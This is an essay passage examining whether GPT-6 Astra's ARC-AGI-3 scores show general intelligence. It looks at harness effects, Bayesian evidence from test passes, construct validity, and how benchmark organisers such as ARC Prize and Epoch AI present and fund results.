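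The most informative missing result is Sol's hidden score with the Provider Adapter. If it were around 25%, Astra would be far ahead with either harness, which would be strong evidence of a large improvement in the model. If it were 80% or more, much of the difference between 7.8% and 62.7% would reflect how well each model plays when it loses its reasoning after every move, which is a narrower skill than learning an unfamiliar game.

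Testers could do the same for Opus 5. Since Strands has published its code, ARC Prize could run it on the hidden games, first with all its tools, then without Python, then without the log. ARC Prize would need to run each version several times and report the average score alongside the best. If the score stayed high without the tools, Opus 5 would be mainly responsible for it. If it fell back to about 30%, the high score would be due to the model and software together.

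## From a high score to general intelligence

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about that model. ARC Prize, which had measured Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, declined to call it AGI. The argument from the scores to AGI runs roughly as follows:

- ARC-AGI-3 requires general reasoning.
- Astra passed it.
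- Nothing less than general intelligence would have been enough to pass.
- So Astra is generally intelligent.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but each of them is open to doubt.

### Checking the premises

ARC Prize lists four abilities that its games test: exploring, modelling what happens, working out a goal, and planning. General intelligence plausibly needs all four, which gives some support to the claim that the games require general reasoning. But the games are much simpler than most situations in which people use these abilities. ARC Prize points out that their mechanics are deterministic. If a key rotates a container once, it will do so again in the same position, so a player can learn a rule from one observation. A doctor who sees one patient recover after taking a drug can't conclude from that alone that the drug works.

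Each game also has a goal that its designer chose and the player must discover. In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat argues that many real problems have no such goal. Someone who wants to protect Venice from flooding must first decide whether to build barriers, raise the city or reduce carbon emissions, and may never know for certain whether the choice was right. Roitblat concludes that no set of problems with known answers can demonstrate generality. Such problems can still provide some evidence of it, but a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 leaves a large part of human problem-solving untested.

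ARC Prize has not set a pass mark for general intelligence, but it believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the benchmark with the Standard harness. Astra fell well short of that, scoring 62.7%. With the Provider Adapter, it scored 99.9%. Both scores are above the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average human tester.

Some direct evidence suggests that a system can do very well on tasks like these without being generally intelligent. Zeng and colleagues reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had not presented as AGI, scored 95% on the public games using their software. Their result is unverified and comes from the easier games.

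The philosopher Ned Block had made a similar point about conversation in 1981. He imagined a machine that talks sensibly by looking up every reply in an enormous stored list. It would pass a conversation test without any intelligence of its own.

Roitblat discusses a puzzle that two very different methods can solve. Two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, and the solver must say whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. They can't, because each domino covers one square of each colour, and the missing corners were the same colour. Someone who sees this can answer the question for larger boards too. A computer could get the same answer by trying every arrangement, but it would have to start again for each new board. A test that uses only the ordinary board cannot distinguish between the two solvers.

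### Tests that AGI must pass and tests that only AGI could pass

Even if any AGI would pass a test, a system that passes it is not necessarily an AGI. Anyone fluent in French can order from a French menu, but so can a tourist who has learned the names of ten dishes. Inferring fluency from the order commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent, which Roitblat objects to in arguments from benchmark scores.

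A test that any AGI would pass is still useful for ruling systems out. ARC Prize says its series aims to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. A gap remains if a system fails tasks that ordinary people find easy, but if it solves them all, the gap may have closed or may remain in abilities these tasks don't test.

Even the claim that any AGI would pass ARC-AGI-3 depends on the pass mark. People are the standard example of general intelligence, yet most would fail if the mark were close to 100%. A fair mark must be low enough for a generally intelligent person to reach it nearly every time, but lowering it also makes the test easier for a narrow system to pass.

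Pfister and Jud have tried to design a test that would be much harder to pass without general intelligence. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* outlines a benchmark of ten simulated worlds. The system gets no information about them beforehand and encounters each only once. In one, it controls a robot on Mars and has to build accommodation for astronauts. In another, it has an alien body on a gas planet in a four-dimensional universe and must produce a particular chemical element. In a third, it can make predictions but cannot act.

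A developer would find it much harder to prepare a system for these worlds than for coloured grids. However, Pfister and Jud concede that the worlds would still have something in common, because people would have to imagine and program them. With enough training, a system could exploit these similarities and have limited success without much intelligence. Pfister and Jud therefore suggest also taking training time into account.

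### What a pass is worth in numbers

If a narrow system could pass a test, a pass can make general intelligence more probable but can't prove it. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability from three estimates: the probability before the test that the system is general, the chance that a general system passes, and the chance that a non-general one passes. The figures below are illustrative because nobody knows the true values.

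If 100 out of 1,000 systems are general, the prior probability that a system is general is 10%. If 95% of the general systems and 30% of the others pass the benchmark, 95 general systems and 270 non-general ones pass. Of the 365 systems that pass, about 26% are general.

Now suppose that non-general systems pass 80% of the time. Then 720 of them pass, and only 95 of the 815 systems that pass, or about 12%, are general. A pass raises the probability that a system is general by less than two percentage points.

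| Chance that a non-general system passes | Probability of general intelligence after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 68% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 26% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 12% | 2.7% |
| 95% | 10% | 10% |

A pass is strong evidence of general intelligence only if non-general systems rarely pass. A failure is strong evidence against it in every row except the last. ARC-AGI therefore gave sceptics a good argument while language models were failing it, but that does not make it equally good at identifying AGI.

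The conclusion also depends on how likely a reader thought general intelligence was before seeing the score. With a 30% pass rate for non-general systems, a reader who started at 50% should end at 76%, while one who started at 1% should end at only 3%. Two people could therefore agree about what ARC-AGI-3 measures and still disagree about whether Astra is generally intelligent.

The same calculation explains why passing a test becomes weaker evidence of general intelligence once developers prepare their systems for it. A general system would nearly always pass anyway, so preparation can hardly raise its chances, but it can raise a non-general system's chances much more, perhaps from 30% to 80%.

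Pfister and Jud see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They observed it in the early ARC contests, where entrants refined their libraries of grid operations and trained programs on artificial puzzles, and some submitted hundreds of entries to probe the hidden test set. This work raised scores without necessarily bringing AGI closer.

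The chance that a non-general system passes ARC-AGI-3 has probably risen quickly. Such a pass seemed very unlikely in March 2026, when every leading model scored below 1%, but by November newer models from Google and OpenAI had scored close to 100%. Anyone who denies that these models are general has to accept that non-general systems can now pass, so they should treat the next pass as weak evidence of generality.

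### The precedents of chess and Go

People have underestimated narrow systems before. Roitblat recalls that Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, argued in 1979 that winning at chess would require general intelligence. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching through possible moves and replies. Go seemed a better test because it has far too many positions for that kind of search, but DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016 and was no more general than Deep Blue.

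In both cases, a task that seemed to require general intelligence turned out to have a narrower solution. People who treated winning at chess as proof of general intelligence assumed a figure near the top of the table above, when the true one was near the bottom. People could easily be making the same mistake about ARC-AGI-3.

But Astra is broader than Deep Blue was, since the same model can play unfamiliar games, write software and prove theorems. Precedents like Deep Blue are a good reason to doubt that only an AGI could pass ARC-AGI-3, but they don't show that Astra lacks general intelligence.

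### The charge of moving goalposts

Many AI researchers have complained that critics name a task as the mark of intelligence, then choose another once a machine can do it. Pfister and Jud acknowledge this pattern. They say people expected chess, Go, image recognition, translation and writing meaningful text to require intelligence, but then denied that the systems that succeeded at them were intelligent.

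Critics who deny that a high score shows general intelligence usually argue that the system works by trying a huge number of possibilities, that the intelligence belongs to its programmers, or that the system fails when the task changes slightly. The last objection is the easiest to defend because researchers can test it. The objection about method is riskier, since almost any method may look unintelligent once people understand it.

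Suppose a critic says before a test that a non-general system has a 5% chance of passing, then raises the figure to 80% after a system passes. The change is reasonable if there is new evidence, such as a lookup program that also passes or a set of slightly altered tasks that the system fails. It is an evasion if the only reason is that a machine has passed, because then no result could count as evidence of general intelligence.

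*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the research and consulting firm Forrester, discusses Astra and argues that independent observers have moved the definition of AGI towards superintelligence instead of admitting that AGI is here. Forrester says it wrote down its own criteria in August 2025. They require software to pursue goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building its own tools.

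Writing criteria down in advance is good practice, but Forrester's are undemanding. The first of its four stages of AGI requires a system to work only "within a specific domain under close supervision", which is hard to reconcile with the word "general". Forrester also says that Astra barely passes the threshold for two of the three criteria, and that Astra loses what it learns during a run when the run ends. As evidence of tool-building, Forrester cites the Python libraries Astra wrote while playing. It mentions them alongside the 62.7% score, but Astra wrote them in a separate test with PRO-LONG, the software that let it run code.

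Chollet is harder to accuse of changing his criteria after the fact. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that he expected any rapid improvement in scores to represent real progress towards AGI, but he did not say that a high score would be AGI. After Astra's result, he accepted that there had been rapid progress.

Marcus had also committed himself in advance, through a bet about ten tasks that he made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024. On the day Astra came out, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew, no AI system had succeeded at any of them. Forrester objects that several look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. That may be a reason to reject them as a definition of AGI, but Marcus did not invent them in response to Astra.

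### Whether ARC scores measure general intelligence

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. ARC-AGI is named after general intelligence, a term with a more specific meaning in psychology. People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do better than average on others, such as memory or abstract puzzles. Psychologists call the factor common to these results *g*. Critics object that no data connect ARC scores with *g*, and there appears to be no published study linking the two.

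*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) uses another distinction from psychology, between fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about novel problems, and crystallised intelligence, a person's accumulated knowledge and know-how. ARC's designers are clearly aiming at fluid intelligence, but a puzzle that looks abstract doesn't necessarily measure it, particularly if the solver has practised on similar ones.

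Researchers could first look for the missing evidence in people. They could give several hundred volunteers a set of ARC-AGI-3 games and standard tests of reasoning, memory, vocabulary and mental speed. If the games measure fluid intelligence, game scores should correlate strongly with reasoning scores and less strongly with vocabulary or hours spent on video games. The researchers could then teach the volunteers something new, such as a programming language, and check whether game scores predict who learns fastest. ARC Prize has already tested about 500 members of the public on the games, so the main extra work would be the other tests.

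Even if a test measured general intelligence in people, that would not show that it does so in machines. Roitblat uses vocabulary as an example. In people, a large vocabulary goes with intelligence, perhaps because quick learners pick up more words. A language model's vocabulary depends on its developer's choices, so it isn't similar evidence of the model's intelligence. Practice can also weaken the link between test scores and intelligence in people. According to the College Board, which runs the SAT, an American university entrance exam, 20 hours of practice raises a student's score by 115 points. A language model may have read far more practice material than any student could.

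To validate ARC-AGI-3 for machines, researchers would therefore have to compare many models and check whether those with higher scores also learn other unfamiliar things more efficiently. The models should all come from about the same time. Most benchmark scores rise from year to year, so if older and newer models were mixed, even two unrelated abilities would appear to be connected.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small would be a good first pair to compare, because they were level on ARC-AGI-1 but far apart on ARC-AGI-3. If Sonnet were also much better at learning an invented language or unfamiliar office software, that would support the idea that ARC-AGI-3 measures a broad ability to learn. If the two models did about equally well, it would probably mean that the benchmark measures something narrower or that the gap in their ARC-AGI-3 scores comes from the harness.

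A model can score very high on one test of "reasoning" and very low on another. Arkoudas and Batzoglou note that OpenAI's o4-mini reportedly scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest in which every answer is a number, slightly ahead of o3. They gave both models logic problems that required complete proofs, which a program checked line by line. On one set, o3 scored 22% and o4-mini 6%, the reverse of their order on the AIME.

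Statisticians can check whether the tasks in a test measure a single ability, whatever that ability may be. Arkoudas and Batzoglou use item response theory, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. In the version they use, the chance that a model solves a task is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the task's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the task separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If this formula fits the results on ARC-AGI-3 well, a single underlying ability may explain most of the differences between models. But practice on similar games could produce the same pattern, so a good fit would not show that the ability is general intelligence.

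### Who called Astra AGI, and on what grounds

Brockman came closest to claiming AGI on OpenAI's behalf. *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, in Live Science, quotes him as saying that people looking back in a couple of years would probably place AGI's creation at about this time, and that "it might be about this model". He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) points out that his claim is about how people will later see the period, and Brockman did not present it as a measurement.

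Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI did not formally claim to have reached AGI in its launch materials. The company's Charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that does most economically valuable work better than people. Even a perfect score on small abstract games can't show that a system meets this definition.

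On 6 September Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". According to Forrester, Marcus answered that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best models scored below 1% on it. Semafor reported then that Huang had recently said AGI was already here, so Astra's results can't have been what first convinced him. Nvidia sells the chips that many AI systems run on, so he has a commercial interest in the claim.

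Neither Chollet nor Knoop called Astra AGI. Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as The Next Web reported. Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had expected and moved his AGI forecast earlier. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), which relays this from The Decoder, does not give the new date.

Chollet's position is consistent because a result can be strong evidence about the speed of progress but weak evidence that progress has reached a particular point. If he expected models to take two years to reach a score and they took one, he has good reason to expect later advances sooner, even if he thinks the test covers only a small part of general intelligence.

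Marcus called Astra impressive and probably a genuine advance, but stressed that his judgement was very tentative. He said that success on ARC-AGI was not proof of AGI, and expected Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He thought it would do best on tasks where a computer can verify the answer.

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, made a related argument in November when he responded to Elon Musk's claim that superintelligence had arrived, although he was not writing about Astra. NDTV (2026) quotes him as saying that AI still can't manage level-5 autonomous driving, meaning driving anywhere without human help, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours. He added that no robot can come close to what an eight-year-old does without training.

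LeCun avoids the fallacy of affirming the consequent because he argues from a failure. If any system with human-level general intelligence could learn to drive in 20 hours, and current systems can't, then they don't have human-level general intelligence. But his premise is debatable. One reader replied that a teenager learning to drive has already had 17 years of training, which is the same problem of unequal prior knowledge that makes Chollet's 2019 formula hard to apply. Driving also requires sight and quick reactions, so a blind person with general intelligence can't learn it. Driving anywhere in all conditions is also a higher standard than passing a driving test.

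### Astra's results on other tests

Several tests are more informative than one if they are independent. If general systems pass each test 95% of the time and others 30%, as assumed earlier, three passes would raise the probability of general intelligence from 10% to 78%. But a single failure would divide the odds by 14, which more than cancels two passes. If the same kind of preparation helps with all three tests, the later passes raise the probability much less.

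Real benchmarks don't have agreed pass marks, so this calculation can't give a probability for Astra, but it shows why Astra's mixed results elsewhere matter. The table compares Astra with either its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI reported the computer-use results, and the company Artificial Analysis measured the rest.

| Test | Astra | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
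| OSWorld 2.0, operating a computer | 72.6%, about 40 minutes per task | Sol: 65.7%, 75 minutes |
| Hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience (lower is better) | 51% | Sol: 92% |
| Artificial Analysis's general index, early September | 61 | Sol: 61; Fable 5.1: 66 |
| Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents | 67 | Fable 5.1: 70 |
| GDPval-AA v2, workplace tasks from 44 occupations | about 80 Elo points below Sol | – |

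On the general index, Astra was level with the model it had beaten by 55 points on ARC-AGI-3. The later scores from Tom's Hardware, which put Astra ahead of Fable 5.1, presumably come from a revised version of this index. In September, Astra was clearly first on Epoch AI's index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks.

Elo points come from direct comparisons between models, as in chess. Under the usual formula, a model rated 80 points lower than its opponent wins about 39% of the time. Pixel Magazine also lists declines in customer support for banks, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

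The Artificial Analysis figures and OpenAI's can both be right, because the companies mostly used different tests, although Live Science presents the former as contradicting the latter. The declines would still be hard to explain if Astra's general intelligence had risen sharply, since a person who suddenly became much better at learning would not usually become worse at office work.

Still, they don't rule out such a rise. Training may have improved one ability while weakening others, and one pair of models is too small a sample to show how the abilities are related.

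Astra's strongest results fit Marcus's expectation that it would do best where a computer can check the work. It solved two of the 68 unsolved mathematics problems in FrontierMath Erdős, and a program verified both proofs. No other model solved any. According to Pixel Magazine, Astra used up to $300 per attempt, and extra runs that did not count towards the official score cost more than $220,000. The proofs are impressive evidence of mathematical ability, but the high cost and automatic checking limit what they show about open-ended work.

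There is little evidence on whether Astra meets OpenAI's own definition of AGI. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a business process with several steps, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks. Without human scores on the same tasks, we can't tell from these results whether it outperforms people. OpenAI has a test called GDPval that compares models' work with that of professionals, but EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) points out that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra. A GDPval result, published with how much human supervision the work required, would be better evidence on whether Astra meets the Charter's definition than a slightly higher ARC-AGI-3 score.

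## How benchmark organisers present a breakthrough

Few people can tell from a score alone whether a result on an unfamiliar test is impressive. The organisation announcing the score helps them judge it by choosing an earlier score and a human standard for comparison, a way to present the cost, and a few strong adjectives. It may also add a disclaimer about AGI and promise a harder test. The table compares ARC Prize's choices for the o3 result with its choices for Astra.

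| Choice | o3, December 2024 | Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores in the opening lines | 75.7%, then 87.5% | 62.7%, then 99.9% |
| Earlier AI scores for comparison | 0% for GPT-3, 5% for GPT-4o | None in the text |
| Human standard | Pay of roughly $5 per task | Median number of moves among people who finished a level |
| Cost | About $27 and $4,560 per task, after two revisions | About $26,000 and $19,000 for all 55 games |
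| Description | "a qualitative shift" | "a noticeable step-function change" |
| Disclaimer | "not an acid test for AGI" | "we are not claiming that it is AGI" |
| Next test | ARC-AGI-2, expected in early 2025 | No date; two possible subjects |

The size of the gain reported in 2024 depended heavily on which earlier score was used for comparison. Compared with GPT-4o's 5%, o3-preview's 75.7% was a gain of 71 points. But in March 2025, ARC Prize published a table that also listed about 50% for o1 Pro and 53.5% for the winning contest entry, which would make the gain 22 to 26 points. GPT-4o was a fair comparison for Chollet's claim about the GPT family, but a poor measure of how far the record had moved. Chollet mentioned o1 without giving its score, and he left the contest programs' combined 81% until near the end.

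In September 2026, ARC Prize compared Astra with people but gave no earlier model's score in the text. Readers had to look elsewhere to find out how much AI had improved, and the most prominent comparison was the misleading one in OpenAI's launch post.

### Praise and disclaimers from 2024 to 2026

In the o3 announcement, Chollet wrote of a "qualitative shift" and also called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". ARC Prize later used almost the same expression for Astra. Chollet based his disclaimer on o3-preview's failures at easy tasks and on his forecast for ARC-AGI-2.

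The foundation's claims for its own tests grew over the next 15 months. In March 2025 it called ARC-AGI-1 "the only benchmark to pinpoint the exact moment" when AI moved beyond memorisation. A year later, *ARC-AGI-3* said the "capstone achievement" of the first two versions was to signal and measure the arrival of reasoning models and the coding tools built on them. ARC Prize went further in its launch post for the third version, claiming that its benchmarks had "predicted and tracked" these breakthroughs.

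ARC-AGI-1 scores did reflect the change, but the phrase "exact moment" is hard to defend because o1-preview had already raised scores three months before o3. The word "only" is also doubtful, since OpenAI reported a large gain on FrontierMath on the same day as the ARC result. The ARC score came out the day OpenAI announced the breakthrough, so ARC Prize would need a dated forecast from before the breakthrough to show that the benchmark predicted it.

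ARC Prize's statements about AGI changed less, but the reasons it gave for them changed. In April 2025, it reported that ARC-AGI-2 "remains unsolved" by the released o3, under a site banner reading "AGI remains unsolved." The banner suggests that a benchmark score could solve AGI, which contradicts the disclaimers. On its page about the upcoming ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize described the gap between people and machines and wrote, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI."

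In April 2026, when ARC Prize released its records of people playing the public games, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Five months later, Astra closed the gap with humans on this test using the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize still declined to call it AGI, now mainly because the games have a narrow scope, predictable mechanics and fixed goals. These are good reasons, but they applied equally in April. ARC Prize did not contradict itself, since it had said at launch that a saturated ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI, but calling the dataset "the receipt" had made the gap in scores sound like the whole case against AGI having been reached.

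### Why a harder test always follows

ARC Prize says it replaces its tests because a saturated test can no longer measure the gap between current AI and AGI, which *ARC-AGI-3* calls "definitionally a moving target". In a review of the 2025 contest (ARC Prize, 2025), Knoop described the "ARC-AGI playbook" as improving the benchmarks in response to AI progress until no tasks remain that are easy for people but hard for AI. He also argued that people who build good benchmarks have to study the technology, point out its flaws and keep adapting.

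According to the o3 announcement, ARC-AGI-2 had been in preparation since 2022 and work on a third version had already begun, so ARC Prize did not invent either test to explain away o3's score.

ARC Prize adapted ARC-AGI-2 to the systems it would test. The designers studied where reasoning models failed and wrote tasks to exploit those weaknesses. They also removed from the evaluation sets every task that a program had solved in the 2020 contest. This makes a test more useful for finding weaknesses, but it also means that the first scores are low by design, which makes later gains look larger.

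Suppose a designer has 1,000 candidate tasks and today's best model solves 500 of them. If the designer keeps only the 500 it fails, that model scores zero on the new benchmark. Next year's model solves the same 500 tasks plus half of the other 500. The best score has then risen from 50% to 75% on the full collection but from 0% to 50% on the benchmark, and people will probably call the benchmark result a breakthrough. ARC Prize did not filter its tasks this strictly, but any preference for tasks that current models fail has some of the same effect.

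The foundation also has an interest in presenting a dramatic result with a disclaimer, because the result attracts attention and the disclaimer preserves the need for another test and for people to fund it. In January 2025, ARC Prize (2025) wrote that after the o3 test "nearly everyone in tech has heard of" a benchmark it had called relatively obscure. The same post announced that ARC Prize was becoming a full nonprofit foundation and wanted ARC-AGI to be a standard for academia, policy and industry. The April 2026 article on human performance ends with a request for donations.

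ARC Prize has also sought to influence policy. In a statement on the US government's AI Action Plan, it reported that the plan had adopted all three of its recommendations, including one to build up a range of independent evaluation organisations. That policy is sensible, and ARC Prize itself could benefit from it.

So the harder successors are both sound method and good for the organisation. In its disclaimers in September 2026, ARC Prize contradicted the president of OpenAI, a company it had shared a stage with, so the disclaimers are not pure self-promotion. A public rule for when to stop making harder benchmarks would be a stronger safeguard. Chollet has offered one by saying that AGI will be here when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. But ARC Prize decides how thoroughly to search for such tasks and what counts as easy.

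The plans for a fourth version may stretch this rule further. In September the foundation said it was exploring how to evaluate "recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation". Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, and very few people can build better AI systems. If ARC-AGI-4 tests this, its designers will have to drop the requirement that ordinary people find the tasks easy, or find a simple form of the ability that ordinary people also have. A program can't mark innovation the way it marks a grid, because nobody knows the right answer in advance.

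### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize launched its third benchmark with the line "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The two figures measure different things. The human figure means that at least two people completed each game, though not necessarily the same two each time. The AI figure is a score for models that each had to play all the games.

In the records for the 25 public games, testers completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the easiest game, r11l, completed it, but only 2 of 14 completed bp35 and 2 of 12 completed sp80. The foundation wrote that "typically five or more" people beat each game, which is true of 16 of the 25 public games. OpenAI's estimate that the average tester scored 48% is a little higher than the completion rate because players earn partial credit for unfinished games.

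These figures also leave out some unsuccessful testers. ARC Prize excluded sessions where people rushed through games with little effort, and it counted an attempt only if the player made more than 30 moves. But testers had one attempt at each game and a soft limit of 20 minutes, so some might have succeeded with more time.

A game can pass the rule of two successes in ten even if few people can solve it. If 10% of the public can solve a game, there is a 26% chance that at least two of ten testers will solve it. With 14 testers, the number bp35 had, the chance is 42%. ARC Prize's designers could also revise a rejected game and test it again. So some games described as solvable by 100% of humans could be too hard for nine people in ten.

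In March 2026 the choice of human standard made little practical difference, because AI scores of less than 1% were far below even the average tester's 48%. The choice became important when scores rose. Astra's 62.7% with the Standard harness is far below "100%" but above 48%, so a writer can describe it as "still well short of humans" or "better than most people". The second description is uncertain, because OpenAI's 48% estimate is for the public games and Astra's score is for the hidden ones.

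A consistent comparison would use the same rule for people and machines. By July 2026, leading models using the official harness had together solved six of the 25 public games, so the share solved by at least one player was 100% for people and 24% for AI. For a single player, the figure was 48% for the average tester and 13.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. People were clearly ahead by both measures, but by less than in the comparison ARC Prize used at launch.

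In *momom2's Shortform*, momom2, a reader of the ARC-AGI-3 paper, called this way of presenting the results "basically p-hacking", meaning choosing an analysis to get a desired result. The accusation goes too far, since ARC Prize published its rules and released the human records for the public games. But momom2 is right that the rules guarantee a high human figure and that the scoring gives almost no credit for playing better than the baseline.

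ARC-AGI-2 had a similar problem. Its designers reported three human figures: the panel's 100%, the panel's average of 60%, and an average success rate of 75% on the final tasks. A model scoring 70% would have been above, below or far below the human level, depending on the figure used. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, the 75% apparently comes mostly from the large public set. ARC Prize printed the 100% and the 60% in adjacent rows of its March 2025 table, which was more informative than the March 2026 launch line.

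Estimates of what it costs to have a person do a task also vary. ARC Prize put the cost at $5 per task in December 2024 and $17 in March 2025. The higher figure included the fee for attending, and the foundation thought the true limit was $2 to $5. o3-preview's smaller run cost five times as much as a person by the $5 figure, but only 1.6 times as much by the $17 figure.

### Sponsors, shared stages and safeguards

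OpenAI has been involved in how ARC Prize tests and presents its models. In December 2024, it chose o3-preview's two compute settings and invited ARC Prize to its launch broadcast. In April 2025, ARC Prize thanked OpenAI for free credits to run more tests on o3. Altman joined Chollet for a public conversation at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026.

ARC Prize's founders paid for its work themselves until early 2025. Later, in *Announcing ARC Prize Verified*, ARC Prize welcomed five AI companies as sponsors of ARC-AGI-3. It promised that donations would not influence testing or scores, and all five donors agreed to its standard testing policy. The same announcement introduced two safeguards:

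- ARC Prize recognises a score as verified only if it comes from the foundation's own testing on hidden tasks.
- An independent academic panel audits the testing process and helps to write public guidelines for it.

The first four members of the panel were the psychologist Todd Gureckis and the computer scientists Guy Van den Broeck, Vishal Misra and Melanie Mitchell. Mitchell's appointment is reassuring because she had publicly criticised the o3 result. But the panel checks how ARC Prize tests models, so it is unclear who checks how ARC Prize describes the results. None of the four academics is among the five early reviewers thanked in the Astra announcement, who include Chollet and Knoop.

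The published results give little sign that OpenAI bought favourable scores. The article that thanked OpenAI for credits also reported that the company's new model scored under 3% on ARC-AGI-2. In September 2026, ARC Prize put Astra's lower score first. Since March 2025, it has also reported a cost with every score, so readers can see when a company has spent heavily for a few more points.

A subtler risk is that an organiser relaxes its rules when an important result is at stake. ARC Prize stated in the April 2026 revision of its paper that the official leaderboard would not use a harness to report scores. OpenAI objected to the official setup in July, and in September ARC Prize began reporting results from both harnesses. According to a June copy of its leaderboard page, ARC Prize also showed only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Astra's twelve runs each cost at least $17,332.

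Both changes are defensible, because the Provider Adapter uses general features available to any customer, and a ban on expensive runs would have hidden the most important result of the year. But a dated list of rule changes, with reasons, would help readers judge whether ARC Prize would have made the same exceptions for a smaller company.

A company can also quote an organiser in its advertising without the disclaimers the organiser publishes on its own website. In its launch post, OpenAI quoted Kamradt as saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark" and was the best model ARC Prize had tested. The quotation does not mention the harness, the 62.7% or the foundation's view that Astra was not AGI. The post also quoted Greg Burnham of Epoch AI: "The story is: end of one era, start of another." ARC Prize could reduce this problem by allowing companies to quote it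 only beside the Standard score.

### Epoch AI, OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI gave OpenAI much more access to FrontierMath than ARC Prize gives companies to its semi-private tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems, and it has the problems and solutions apart from a holdout set of 50. ARC Prize's semi-private tasks pass through a company's computers during a test, but the answers do not.

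Epoch AI was slow to disclose that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI reported that o3 had solved about 25% of the benchmark. *bruce's Shortform* points out that the version of the FrontierMath paper that thanks OpenAI for its support dates from the same day. A post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, then drew wider attention to the funding. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the post claimed that most of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had expected only Epoch AI to use them.

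Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that the institute should have pushed harder to be open about its partnership with OpenAI, especially with the mathematicians involved. He said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. One reader replied, "Get that agreement in writing." The holdout set meant to allow an independent check did not exist yet. An OpenAI employee denied that the company had used the problems in developing o3. Nobody has shown otherwise, but outsiders could not check the denial at the time.

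Epoch AI now states OpenAI's support on the benchmark's own page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. It has also created tests whose answers no one could have seen beforehand. FrontierMath Erdős consists of problems that were unsolved when Epoch AI chose them. In an official run, Epoch AI gives each model one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It lists solutions from other runs separately, and it records the latest date covered by the models' training data so that readers can check whether a solution was already public. In July, Epoch AI announced that it was expanding another collection of open research problems (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Such tests also need no average human score, because no mathematician had solved the problems.

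In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the 12 June update, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 338 in the benchmark. If correct solutions to the problems with fatal errors got no credit, a model that solved everything would have scored about 67% on the old version.

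According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, scores rose after the correction but the order of the models stayed much the same. Earlier comparisons between models were therefore roughly right, even though the percentages were too low. But anyone who compares a score from 2025 with one from late 2026 will mistake some of the rise caused by the correction for progress. This applies to Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, which OpenAI declared saturated in September after Astra scored 98% on the corrected problems.

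### Names that make claims, and scales that run out

A benchmark's name can suggest a conclusion before any system has taken the test. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions, sounds like the final obstacle before machines surpass people. In OpenAI's launch table, Astra scored 57.2% on it and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. The same table includes another "last exam", Agents' Last Exam, which is a set of office tasks. The name ARC-AGI similarly encourages the misunderstanding that passing the test would amount to AGI. By December 2024, Chollet had written "dozens of times" that it would not.

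METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, has been more cautious about high results. It estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. For Claude Mythos Preview, it gave "at least 16 hours" instead of a precise figure.

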